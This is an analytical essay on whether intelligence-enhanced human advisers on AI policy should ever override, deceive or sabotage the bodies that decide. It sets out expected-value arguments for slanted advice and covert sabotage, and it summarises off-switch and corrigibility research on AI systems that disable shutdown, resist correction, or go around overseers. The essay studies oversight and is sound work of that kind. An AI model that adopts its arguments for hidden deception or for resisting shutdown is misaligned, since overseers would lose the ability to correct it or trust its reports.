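# Unilateral action by enhanced advisers who think the deciders are wrong

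## The advisory arrangement and the ways of departing from it

Human intelligence amplification is the attempt to make people much more intelligent, whether by selecting or editing the genes of embryos, by putting implants in the brain, or by some method not yet developed. Most of the debate about it concerns parents and their future children. But a small group of writers who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity hope that enhanced researchers could solve the problem of AI alignment, which is how to get an AI system far more capable than any human to pursue the aims people would want it to. They think everyone who has tried to solve this problem so far has failed.

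If a few enhanced people come to understand a matter of life and death much better than everyone else, who should decide what to do about it? One answer is that the enhanced people should advise and unenhanced people should decide. Whether this arrangement works depends on what the advisers do when they believe the stakes are very high and the deciders are wrong.

### The enhancement proposal

The best-known statement comes from *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not consider alignment unsolvable, but they think researchers are so far from a solution that a researcher's belief in having found one is poor evidence that it works. Many AI researchers who also find the problem daunting would like to hand it to AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able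 to solve what the best human researchers cannot would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether the scheme it proposed was safe.

Proponents of human enhancement argue that people come "pre-aligned", since a person one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would still have a human brain, human emotions and roughly the same social motives as everyone else. They also expect enhanced people to notice and correct their own errors. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that ordinary people have some chance of telling who is kind, and that enhanced people might reduce the danger in other ways, such as through better treaties and policies, even if they also failed to solve alignment.

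Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering, has argued the case at greater length, partly, by Benson-Tilsen's own account, out of respect for Yudkowsky's judgment. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) centers on problems that allow only one attempt. People who survive their failures can learn by trial and error. An AI that kills everyone leaves no second try, so people have to rely on theory instead of experiment, and humanity is short of the ideas it would need. Somebody who wants a large effect, whether good or bad, can keep experimenting until something happens. Benson-Tilsen concludes that a large increase in intelligence, perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius, would help careful people more than reckless ones.

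None of these writers offers enhancement as a way to win the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human minds. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that AI development stop first, because enhanced researchers would probably fail under the pressure of an arms race, whereas a large number of them with years or decades to work might succeed. Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area*, a post of March 2026, also ranks a pause as the top priority and adds that in the long run "you still need an out". A halt needs somebody to enforce it and, eventually, somebody to decide whether to lift it and for which AI design. Enhanced advisers would have the most to say about that decision, and an error in it would do the most harm.

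No method available in 2026 comes close to what the proposal needs. American companies already score embryos for predicted IQ, but Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, puts the predictive power of such genetic scores at about 10% on average, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine declared in December 2025 that current evidence does not support their accuracy, safety or clinical value. One company, Nucleus Genomics, uses a model that projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*; even at face value, that is less than half of Benson-Tilsen's lower figure. Scientists have edited human embryos at the one-cell stage in the laboratory, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, but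 the United States and many other countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) adds that an edit often reaches only some of an embryo's cells, and that a test on the few cells a clinic can safely remove may miss this. The start-up that Stein (2026) profiled in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* targets disease-causing genes rather than intelligence. Implants also serve a different purpose. Neuralink, which has worked with just over 30 participants, obtained permission in November 2026 for a late-stage trial of a device that lets people with paralysis control a computer, as Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Benson-Tilsen sees no clear way from such devices to much higher intelligence, and in *SFF's HSEE grant round;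 human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026) favours genetic methods, although these can benefit only future children, who would then need about two decades to become researchers.

Nobody has yet worked with an enhanced adviser, so any safeguard for the relationship is untested. The proposers, Yudkowsky and Soares, accept that it needs safeguards. They concede that a team of enhanced researchers could run into principal-agent problems, which arise when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose knowledge and wishes differ from its own. They say these problems matter much more in a group tasked with creating superintelligence, and they call it entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab. They expect the danger to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution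 with well-designed incentives.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists dangers of enhancing people, including some arguments that Benson-Tilsen, its author, does not fully believe. Society has learned to deal with people of ordinary ability, and it might be worse at noticing when enhanced people are mistaken, lying or overconfident. Enhanced people might trust themselves too much because they are the cleverest people around, including on when it is acceptable to break a norm. The first generation might form a close community whose members seldom correct one another. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that anyone could or should reserve enhancement for the morally good, which conflicts with the hope of selecting kind people. An institution could still choose which enhanced people to employ as advisers, but it could not control who else became enhanced or what they did outside it.

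### How the arrangement works

Yudkowsky and Soares leave the design of their institution open. One option is the advisory arrangement, in which enhanced people recommend and unenhanced people decide. An enhanced adviser is someone whose enhancement has raised their intelligence well above the ordinary range, and whose role ends with the recommendation. A decider is an unenhanced person or body with the formal right to accept or reject that recommendation.

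Suppose a group of governments has halted AI development and set up a commission with the sole right to permit a new system. The commission asks the advisers a question, such as whether a proposed alignment scheme is safe enough to build on, and gives them the staff, computers and confidential material they need. The advisers study and debate the question, possibly for years, then submit a recommendation with their reasons. The commission questions them, perhaps seeks a second opinion from unenhanced experts or a separate group of enhanced advisers, and orders whatever tests it can. It then accepts the recommendation, rejects it, postpones the decision or sends the work back. After that, the advisers owe the commission deference, which means they act in accordance with its decision even if they still disagree.

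If only enhanced people have the skill to build the system the deciders choose, they will settle many details that no decider understands, and it becomes harder to distinguish recommending from deciding. A commission that wants to keep the two separate has a reason to prefer plans that ordinary engineers can carry out, even if the results are somewhat worse.

The deciders can check a fair amount of what an adviser tells them. They can have a computer verify a mathematical proof that none of them could have found, repeat an experiment, recalculate a figure, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. But they cannot check advice that rests on judgment, such as claims that a proof's assumptions describe the system somebody will actually build, that the list of dangers is complete, that a promising line of research will come to nothing, or that waiting ten more years would be worthwhile. An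 adviser may be right about all of these and still have no evidence to offer except a trained sense of the problem.

Alignment seems to contain an unusual amount of advice of this sort. According to Benson-Tilsen, most of the important difficulties appear only in kinds of AI systems that do not yet exist, so current experiments give little relevant information, and many open questions are philosophical ones that nobody yet knows how to pose. In this account, progress depends on wisdom, patience, taste in what deserves attention and a readiness to find flaws in one's own ideas. Benson-Tilsen gives this as a reason why higher IQ might help alignment less than it helps the building of more powerful AI. An outsider would struggle to audit the results for the same reason.

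This arrangement is in tension with the argument for using humans in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares reject AI-written alignment schemes partly because nobody could check them, but a scheme from an enhanced human would be hardly easier for an unenhanced commission to check. The commission would have better grounds to trust a fellow human's motives and a better chance of understanding an explanation, which may well be a real advantage. But its verdict will often depend on whether it trusts the adviser, and it may refuse a scheme without having found any flaw in it. A refusal from people who could not follow the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was wrong.

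### Seven steps open to an adviser who disagrees

In a hypothetical case, the commission is about to approve a system, but one adviser is convinced that the system's alignment scheme will fail. The commission has heard the adviser's reasons and has not accepted them.

Internal dissent is the mildest response. The adviser puts the objection in writing, asks for another hearing, or insists that the minutes record the disagreement. This is hardly a departure from the arrangement, since the deciders would lose most of the benefit of having advisers if the advisers kept quiet after the first refusal.

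An adviser who resigns withdraws their labour but leaves the decision with the commission. A single resignation deprives the commission of one source of advice and sends a signal to anyone watching. But if the enhanced formed the close community that Benson-Tilsen describes and all threatened to resign together, the commission might have nobody to replace them, and the threat would work as a veto.

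An adviser may also bypass a superior and appeal to someone higher, in this case the heads of government who appointed the commission. This offends the people bypassed and often breaks a rule, but it still leaves the decision to someone with the right to make it.

In open public dissent, the adviser argues against the commission in print or before a parliament, under their own name and without using confidential material. The commission keeps its right to decide but faces pressure from voters and politicians. This is normal politics when the speaker isn't enhanced, but Benson-Tilsen worries that enhanced people might be especially able to talk society into a mistake. If so, openness would protect the public less than usual.

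A leak is the unauthorised release of confidential information to outsiders. The adviser might send a newspaper the test results that the commission has ruled should stay confidential. The commission still rules on the AI system, but the adviser, acting alone, has overturned its ruling on confidentiality.

Shaded advice is advice that the adviser deliberately slants or leaves incomplete so that the deciders choose what the adviser wants. For example, the adviser believes that the system has a 10% chance of catastrophic failure but reports 40%, or doesn't mention a cheap repair that would make the system acceptable. The commission deliberates and votes as usual, and no one appears to have broken a rule.

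An adviser who takes direct action bypasses the vote. If the adviser thinks the deciders are rash, he or she might sabotage the system by planting a fault in its code. An adviser who thinks they are too timid might secretly build a system they have forbidden, believing that it will work and that people are dying because of the delay. Enhanced advisers could err in either direction, so a safeguard against recklessness in only the deciders or only the advisers would miss one of the two kinds of case.

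These steps can be sorted by who makes the decision afterwards and by whether the act is open, meaning that the deciders learn what happened and who did it.

| Step | Who makes the decision afterwards | Is the act open? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal dissent | The deciders | Yes |
| Resignation | The deciders, with less advice | Yes |
| Appeal over a superior's head | A higher decider | Yes, to the higher decider |
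| Open public dissent | The deciders, under outside pressure | Yes |
| Leak | The deciders on the main question, the adviser on secrecy | The release is visible; the source usually hides |
| Shaded advice | In substance, the adviser | No |
| Direct action | The adviser | Sometimes |

An adviser acts unilaterally by substituting their own judgment for the deciders' without the deciders' consent. This includes slanting advice as well as acting directly, because when the advice is rigged, the commission makes the decision only on paper. Leaking partly counts as unilateral action, but resignation, appeal and public dissent normally do not, even when they anger people.

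Openness matters because the deciders can respond to an act they know about. They can argue back, dismiss the adviser, repair the damage or think again. A saboteur who confesses the next morning has taken one decision away from the commission, which can reverse the result if the damage is reparable. But if an adviser slants every report for ten years, the commission loses control of all its decisions while believing it still has it.

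Visible rule-breaking is a poor measure of how far somebody has departed from the arrangement. An adviser who goes over a superior's head can openly break the chain of command and still leave the right to decide untouched, whereas one who shades advice can look perfectly obedient. This should worry a commission more when its advisers are enhanced. If Benson-Tilsen is right that society would be worse at detecting their errors and lies, greater intelligence makes hidden departures safer for the adviser but does nothing to hide a resignation or a signed article.

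### The Bletchley Park letter

A wartime case tests this sorting. In 1941 the Government Code and Cypher School at Bletchley Park was reading German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. Its codebreakers were not enhanced, but they were specialists whose work few outsiders could judge, and they thought officials were letting that work suffer. On 21 October four of them, Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, wrote directly to the prime minister, Winston Churchill, who had visited them the month before. *Letter to Winston Churchill* (2004) reproduces the full text, with an introduction by Jack Copeland.

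Their requests were small. A section that processed naval Enigma had stopped its night shifts for lack of staff, which delayed finding the naval keys by at least twelve hours every day. About twenty untrained clerks would allow the shifts to resume, and about twenty trained typists would deal with a backlog of intercepts from the Middle East dating from May. Officials had promised in July that members of the Women's Royal Naval Service would take over testing the bombes' output, but nothing had happened. The four said that they had spent months trying the normal channels, were writing entirely on their own initiative, and meant no criticism of Commander Travis, who was responsible for the Enigma teams.

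Milner-Barry took the letter to London and handed it to one of Churchill's aides at 10 Downing Street. The next day Churchill told General Ismay, his chief military assistant, to give the codebreakers "all they want on extreme priority". The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* records that Ismay answered on 18 November that the staff were arriving very rapidly, though the task was not quite complete. Milner-Barry recalled that conditions began to improve almost from the day of the letter. In *Action This Day* (2021), an episode of the Bletchley Park podcast, Thomas Cheetham treats the letter as one part of a wider story and suggests that Churchill's influence may not explain all of the changes.

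The letter broke the chain of command. It caused tension at Bletchley, where the four signatories were nicknamed the "wicked uncles", and Milner-Barry remembered a wry remark from Commander Denniston about their unorthodox behaviour. But the letter left the decision with Churchill, who could have refused their request. They marked it for the prime minister only, so the secret stayed with a man entitled to know it. They did not divert typists from another office or give the story to a newspaper.

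The four signed their names and told Churchill that they were acting without instructions, but their own superiors seem to have learned of the letter only later. An appeal can thus be open to the person who decides and hidden, for a time, from the people it bypasses. Openness to the decider matters more for the advisory arrangement, and Churchill, who had the right to decide, knew exactly who was asking and on whose authority. The bypassed managers had a different grievance, which was that they had lost the chance to give him their side before he acted.

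The letter's writers were also honest about facts that weakened their case. They acknowledged that labour was scarce everywhere, that its allocation was a matter of priorities, and that their needs would no doubt be met in the long run. They also said that the shortage in bombe testing, one of their three specific complaints, had not actually delayed their results. Someone trying to slant the advice would have left that out, and Churchill could not easily have noticed the omission.

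The four codebreakers had an easier task than an enhanced adviser might, in two respects. First, Churchill could judge their request without understanding codebreaking. An official could count typists and confirm that the night shifts had stopped, and an order for forty more clerks and typists was a small commitment that was easy to reverse. An adviser who asks a head of government to stop an AI project because its alignment scheme feels wrong offers no comparable evidence to check. Second, the codebreakers' quarrel was with officials below Churchill who had been slow to act, and Churchill himself had not turned them down. If he had read the letter and refused, they would have had no higher wartime authority to appeal to, and would have had to accept his answer or take one of the steps they had so far avoided.

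## The argument for overriding the deciders

An adviser who has tried every permitted step and still expects the deciders to cause a disaster can make a short argument for acting alone. In the earlier example, a commission is about to approve an AI system whose alignment scheme one adviser expects to fail. The argument for acting alone has six premises.

1. The outcome would be very bad: the system would escape human control and kill a great many people.
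2. The commission's approval will lead to that outcome.
3. The adviser knows this better than the commission does.
4. The adviser's act, such as planting a fault in the system's code, would prevent it.
5. No permitted step would prevent it in time.
6. The cost of breach, which is the harm done by breaking the advisory arrangement itself, whether or not the adviser is right, is smaller than the harm prevented.

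If all six premises are true and only consequences count, the adviser should act. Someone who thinks deceiving colleagues is wrong in itself can accept every premise and still refuse, though many people who hold that view make an exception when enough lives are at stake. An adviser who thinks the commission is too timid can make the same argument for secretly building a system it has forbidden.

Any of the premises may be false. The outcome may be bad but recoverable, if engineers would notice the system failing and could stop it. The approval may matter less than the adviser thinks, because later tests would expose the flaw anyway. Or a government outside the agreement may be about to build the same system, in which case sabotaging the commission's version would save nobody.

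To know better than the commission, the adviser has to be right about more than alignment. The commission may have approved the system because it has secret evidence that a member government will otherwise abandon the halt, and the adviser may have little expertise in judging that. Yudkowsky, who now proposes enhancement, gave another reason for doubt in an older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. People may have evolved to start revolutions in the sincere belief that they are morally better than those in power, and then to serve themselves without having planned to. If so, an adviser's sincere conviction that the commission has forfeited its right to decide is poor evidence that it has. Proponents of enhancement count an ordinary human brain, with ordinary human motives, as an advantage over AI, but this tendency would come with them.

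The act may also fail. Engineers may find the planted fault within a week, and a commission that has just caught a saboteur will not want to hear the saboteur's reasons. A permitted step may also remain. The Bletchley codebreakers spent months on the normal channels and still had a legitimate appeal left, which was to write to Churchill. An adviser who has lost two hearings can conclude too quickly that resigning or publishing a signed article would achieve nothing.

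The harm from a breach is the hardest to estimate. After discovering sabotage, a commission may ignore the next warning even if it is sound, or it may get rid of its advisers altogether. President Nixon may have abolished his science committee for a similar reason. Member governments may also stop trusting the body that keeps the halt in place.

### How confident the adviser must be

No adviser will be certain of all this, so the argument depends on how much confidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the adviser is right, *B* the gain from acting if so, *H* the harm from acting if the adviser is wrong, and *K* the cost of breach, which falls due in both cases. Compared with accepting the commission's decision, acting has an expected value of

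*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *K*.

This is positive when *p*(*B* + *H*) is greater than *H* + *K*. The adviser should therefore act only if

*p* > (*H* + *K*) / (*B* + *H*).

| Gain if right (*B*) | Harm if wrong (*H*) | Cost of breach (*K*) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.93 |

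With 100 at stake on either side, the adviser needs to be 60% confident. With 1,000 at stake and the same harm from breaking the arrangement, 51% is enough. Without an arrangement, the threshold would be 50% in both cases, so raising the stakes tenfold reduces the arrangement's effect from ten percentage points to one. An arrangement meant for decisions about human survival would therefore restrain its advisers least in those decisions.

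A defender of the arrangement can reply that the harm from a breach should rise with the stakes. If a commission regularly makes decisions worth 1,000, whoever destroys trust in its advisers puts the next such decision at risk as well as this one. If that harm is 200, the adviser again needs to be 60% confident. This reply is good as long as there will be later decisions to protect. It is much weaker if the adviser believes the commission is about to make the last decision anyone will make, as people who fear extinction from AI believe about releasing a badly aligned superintelligence.

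Unequal stakes move the threshold further than the cost of breach does. Sabotaging a safe system may only cause a delay, while sabotaging a fatal one saves everybody. In the row of the table with a gain of 1,000 and a harm of 100, an adviser should plant the fault even while thinking it nearly 90% likely that the commission is right. An adviser who wants to build a forbidden system needs to be about 93% sure of being right, because success brings the benefits forward by some years and failure may be fatal. The formula therefore permits stopping things at much lower confidence than starting them. But sabotage may do more harm than a delay. If it leads governments to abandon the halt, the harm may be as large as the one the saboteur feared.

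It is also easy to set *p* too high. *p* is the probability that the first five premises are all true, not the probability that the alignment scheme will fail. An adviser who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose possible mistakes about them are independent, should be only 59% sure of all five, just short of the 60% in the table's first row. That is a little harsh, because sabotage that doesn't work does less harm than sabotage of a safe system. But a person who is very sure of the central technical claim will tend to carry that confidence over to the other premises.

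Finally, much of the harm from a breach occurs only if somebody discovers it. If the commission has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the sabotage, and all the harm to the arrangement comes from discovery, the expected harm drops from 20 to 2 and the threshold in the first row drops from 60% to 51%. By this calculation, hidden acts are easier to justify than open ones, even though the deciders cannot respond to hidden acts.

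### Sidgwick's enlightened few

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took this argument further than most of its supporters would like. In *Methods of Ethics*, he considers when a utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, may break a rule that people in general ought to keep. Some exceptions are harmless because anyone in the same position could make them. If it is right to lie about one's vote when the ballot is secret, it is right for every voter, and the exception is only a more refined rule. Other exceptions are harmless only because few people make them, just as a bridge can safely carry a single traveller but would break under an army.

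Sidgwick thought that a utilitarian might also claim an exception for "a class of persons defined by exceptional qualities of intellect, temperament, or character". A community of enlightened utilitarians would accept this exception, but announcing it in an actual community might weaken ordinary morality more than it improved it, because people without those qualities would use it too. He concluded that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and to recommend to friends what one should not recommend in public. He added that this doctrine, which philosophers call esoteric morality, should itself stay fairly secret, and that it might be better for ordinary people to reject the conclusions meant for an "enlightened few".

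An enhanced adviser almost by definition has exceptional qualities of intellect. But Sidgwick warned that a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that approving such a violation of a moral rule would do no harm on the whole. He also warned that concealment usually damages the agent's own habits of truthfulness and shields the act from other people's disapproval, one of the main restraints on bad conduct. When a profession or a section of society had relaxed a moral rule for itself, he expected that its members had usually done so for their own convenience and not for the community's benefit.

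Sidgwick also saw that in a society of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie on the ground that others in the same position would not lie, because the others would be reasoning in the same way. The enhanced advisers in a single institution would be close to such a society, since they would have similar abilities, training and fears. An adviser who decides to slant a report because they think the commission is mistaken should expect colleagues to have had the same idea. If all the advisers do this, the commission has no reliable advice.

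Most people believe that rebellion is sometimes necessary, but also that governments should always resist it and punish its leaders, since otherwise people would rebel without good cause. Sidgwick concluded that it may be best for one person to do an act and for everybody else to condemn it. On this view, the commission could be right to dismiss and prosecute a saboteur who had been right to act, and an adviser who accepts Sidgwick's reasoning has no grounds for asking to be spared.

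In *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of their earlier article *Secrecy in consequentialism*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013) defend Sidgwick on behalf of consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by their results. In one of their examples, a general is supposed to imprison a deserter for life but secretly spares him because he has two small children. If this became known, other fathers would desert and weaken the army, so the general's act is right only if it stays secret. They also consider a surgeon who could kill one patient without anyone ever suspecting it and save four others with the organs. They accept that the killing would be right under perfect secrecy and perfect foresight, but add that no actual surgeon has such foresight and that it is probably best to tell doctors, in private as well as in public, never to consider it.

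Their dispute with the philosopher Brad Hooker comes closest to the case of the enhanced adviser. Hooker holds that people should follow the code of rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it. He imagines a million people who can understand only very simple rules, and one genius who would do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker says the genius should still follow the simple rules, unless doing so would lead to disaster.

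De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that allowing this exception concedes the argument. In their example the genius is a soldier, and the army can hold off an unjust invader only if the others never leave their posts without orders. The genius correctly sees that resistance in one battle is futile, runs, and survives. When a television reporter asks why, an honest answer would teach the others to judge for themselves when to run, which would itself be disastrous, so the genius has to invent a story. A rule that permits exceptions to prevent disaster can therefore also require deceit. An enhanced adviser who breaks the arrangement over AI will always believe a disaster is coming, so a rule with this exception would not restrain the adviser at all.

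### The publicity objection

Many philosophers reject esoteric morality because they think people must be able to state a moral principle openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. John Rawls and Bernard Gert built a similar condition into their accounts of morality. *Publicity in morality* (2010), Hooker's reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching, general acceptance and justifying one's behaviour to others.

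De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that this settles a moral question by definition. Someone can sensibly ask whether to do an act that will have the best results only if it stays secret, and defining morality as a set of public rules doesn't answer the question. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, agrees that most versions of the objection are weak and offers another. A moral theory implies that certain people should bear certain burdens, and whether someone can justifiably be asked to accept a burden depends heavily on how things look from that person's position. Nobody can give people such a justification while hiding it from them. If a saboteur turns out to be wrong, people will go without the system's benefits because of a decision they never had the chance to question. A strict consequentialist can still reply that the chance to question it matters only for its effects.

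Kant's test works better on advisers than on some of the cases he intended it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the police cannot announce the date of a raid without ruining it, but nobody thinks this makes the raid unjust. They can still announce that they carry out surprise raids, and a commission could likewise openly agree that its advisers will keep some test results secret. But an adviser who announced the policy "I slant my reports when I am confident and the stakes are high" could not expect the reports to have their effect.

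The policy also does harm before anybody acts on it. Suppose the members of the commission have read Sidgwick too, and come to believe that their advisers report a 40% chance of catastrophe when they mean 10%. They will then treat a report of 40% as 10%, and an adviser who believes the danger is 40% has no way to tell them. Some of the harm of breach therefore comes from what the deciders reasonably expect of people who accept the argument, rather than from getting caught, and keeping a particular act secret does not reduce it.

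De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves think consequentialists should nearly always favour openness. People depend on a shared moral code, generally dislike being deceived, and can correct a plan only if they hear about it. The philosopher Bernard Williams mocked Sidgwick's position as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reject the charge but accept much of the worry behind it. They say that colonial administrators who discussed policy only with one another would tend to persuade themselves that whatever served the empire was best, and that members of an elite rarely have trouble justifying their own privileges.

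In an interview reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the podcaster Joe Walker asked Singer for a historical deception of this kind that had worked. Singer could not think of one on the spot and instead named a failure, the invasion of Iraq. He believed that some of the people around George W. Bush knew Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction but thought they could create a democracy. Walker had already noted that successful deceptions may never come to light.

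### When being overruled is worth having

So far the adviser's confidence has been a fixed number. But a refusal from sensible people is evidence, and it should make the adviser less confident. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an AI paper on when a robot would let a person switch it off, gives a simple model of how much that evidence is worth. The robot tries to do what is good for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to permit it.

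The enhanced adviser can be compared to the robot, and the commission to the person. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly compares machines that resist correction to an employee crafty enough to use legal technicalities or manipulation to defeat every attempt at dismissal. The comparison between the robot and the adviser holds only if the adviser shares the commission's basic aims, because an adviser who wants something else has no reason to treat the commission's verdict as information about what to do.

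Suppose the adviser's plan is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the adviser thinks it 80% likely to be good. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and dropping the plan is worth 0. Deferring to a commission that never erred would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the commission would permit the plan if it was good and stop it if it was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a robot and its human overseer. If the overseer is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good, because such an overseer would stop the plan only if it was bad.

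Real commissions err. Let *e* be the rate at which this one stops good plans and permits bad ones. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*,

which is more than 4 as long as *e* is below 1/3. An adviser who is 80% confident should leave the decision even to a commission that gets three plans in ten wrong. But if the adviser is 98% confident, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so the commission has to err less than about 4% of the time. Few human bodies would meet that standard on a hard technical question.

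The result is the same if the adviser waits for the verdict and then reconsiders. Suppose the commission errs one time in five. A refusal should lower the first adviser's confidence from 80% to 50%, because a mistaken refusal of a good plan (0.8 × 0.2) and a correct refusal of a bad one (0.2 × 0.8) are equally likely. Going ahead would then have an expected value of −5. The more confident adviser drops only from 98% to about 92% and still expects to gain nearly 8 by defying the commission.

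Multiplying the 10 and the 20 by a hundred changes none of these limits. In this model, high stakes alone give an adviser no reason to override the commission, and the reason has to come from the adviser's confidence. Adding a cost of breach strengthens the case for deferring considerably. If that cost is 2 on the original scale, the adviser who is 80% confident should defer to a commission that errs up to half the time, and the adviser who is 98% confident should defer to one that errs up to about 24% of the time. As in the threshold formula, this effect fades if the stakes grow and the cost of breach does not.

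The confidence and the error rate are the adviser's own estimates, and they are likely to be wrong together. People who overrate their own judgment tend to underrate the judgment of those who disagree with them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. An enhanced adviser may come to see the commission as the toddler, and will sometimes be right. A commission that cannot follow the reasoning at all may be right no more often than chance, in which case the adviser learns nothing from its refusal.

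For a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to defer as

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here E[*π*′] measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the plan's true value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The incentive is stronger when the robot is more uncertain and when the person has better judgment. It is weaker when the robot strongly expects the plan to be good or bad. An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but making an adviser more doubtful than the evidence warrants also has a drawback. The paper also shows that a robot with too much uncertainty loses value because it can no longer choose well.

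Later work has extended the model, which still depends on the machine's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove again, for a person of limited rationality, that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many rounds, where the incentive to ask comes from rewards that the machine learns. For human advisers, these rewards would correspond more to pay, standing and penalties than to humility.

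### Why doubt may not be enough

An agent can be uncertain in the wrong way. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers machines that learn what people value by observing them. In one example, because of a programmer's mistake, the machine has a 90% chance of holding the correct formula for human value and a 10% chance of holding one with a sign error, which makes a loss look like a gain. The faulty formula ranks one option above the alternative whatever the person values, so a faulty machine takes that option regardless of the person's orders. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, the person loses 50 as a result, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The person can never win more than 2, and so loses on average whatever orders he or she gives.

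Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey, because it uses the same faulty formula to decide. If the designers force it to obey, the person can secure an average of 0.9. But the losses return if the machine can find a path around the point where a person could stop it. Carey concludes that the off switch should be a small, simple component that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the machine's reasoning is wrong. The machine should also have no incentive to remove or bypass the switch.

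An adviser who defers only when a calculation recommends it is like Carey's faulty machine. If the adviser has misjudged what is at stake, the same error affects the calculation about whether to defer, so deference fails in the cases where the commission needs it most. An adviser can also get around the commission, much as a machine can get around its switch, by obeying every ruling but leaving the dangerous question out of every report, so that the commission never rules on it. Carey's remedy is harder to apply here, since nobody can install a separately verified component in a person. The nearest equivalent is a firm commitment to accept the commission's verdict without recalculating, even when the adviser believes that doing so will lead to disaster.

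Yudkowsky's side of AI safety has a more general objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley group of Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors. In the game, the robot defers because the person knows something it doesn't. A more capable machine could do better by learning everything it could from people's behaviour and then acting on its own conclusions, averaging over any remaining uncertainty. From then on it would gain nothing by deferring, and if it foresaw this, it would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off before it had finished learning.

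That is dangerous because the machine may start with a mistaken idea of what would count as learning human values, and more evidence would then make it more confident in the wrong answer. The 2022 essay describes an AI that means to satisfy human preferences, has settled on filling the universe with paperclips, and is unsure only which colour people like best. Its doubt about the colour gives it no reason to accept correction about the paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limit of their model, in which the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide.

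An enhanced adviser could reach the same point by ordinary means. After years of hearings, the adviser may know every argument the commission has, which members find which ones persuasive, and how they will vote. If the adviser predicted a refusal and has already weighed and rejected the reasons for it, the refusal should hardly change the adviser's mind. A more intelligent adviser would reach this point sooner, because the deciders would be easier to predict. After that, an adviser who still defers must do so because of the bad consequences of a breach, a commitment that does not depend on the calculation, or a suspicion that he or she has weighed the arguments wrongly in a way that further thought would not reveal.

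## Whether greater intelligence makes an adviser's confidence reliable

An adviser who overrides the deciders has to trust their own confidence. Whether they should depends on their calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated adviser makes a hundred claims with 90% confidence, about ninety are true. Calibration differs from accuracy. An adviser who is right 60% of the time and claims only 60% confidence gives the deciders little help but doesn't mislead them. An adviser who is right 85% of the time knows more, but if they always claim 99% confidence, they will override the deciders far too often.

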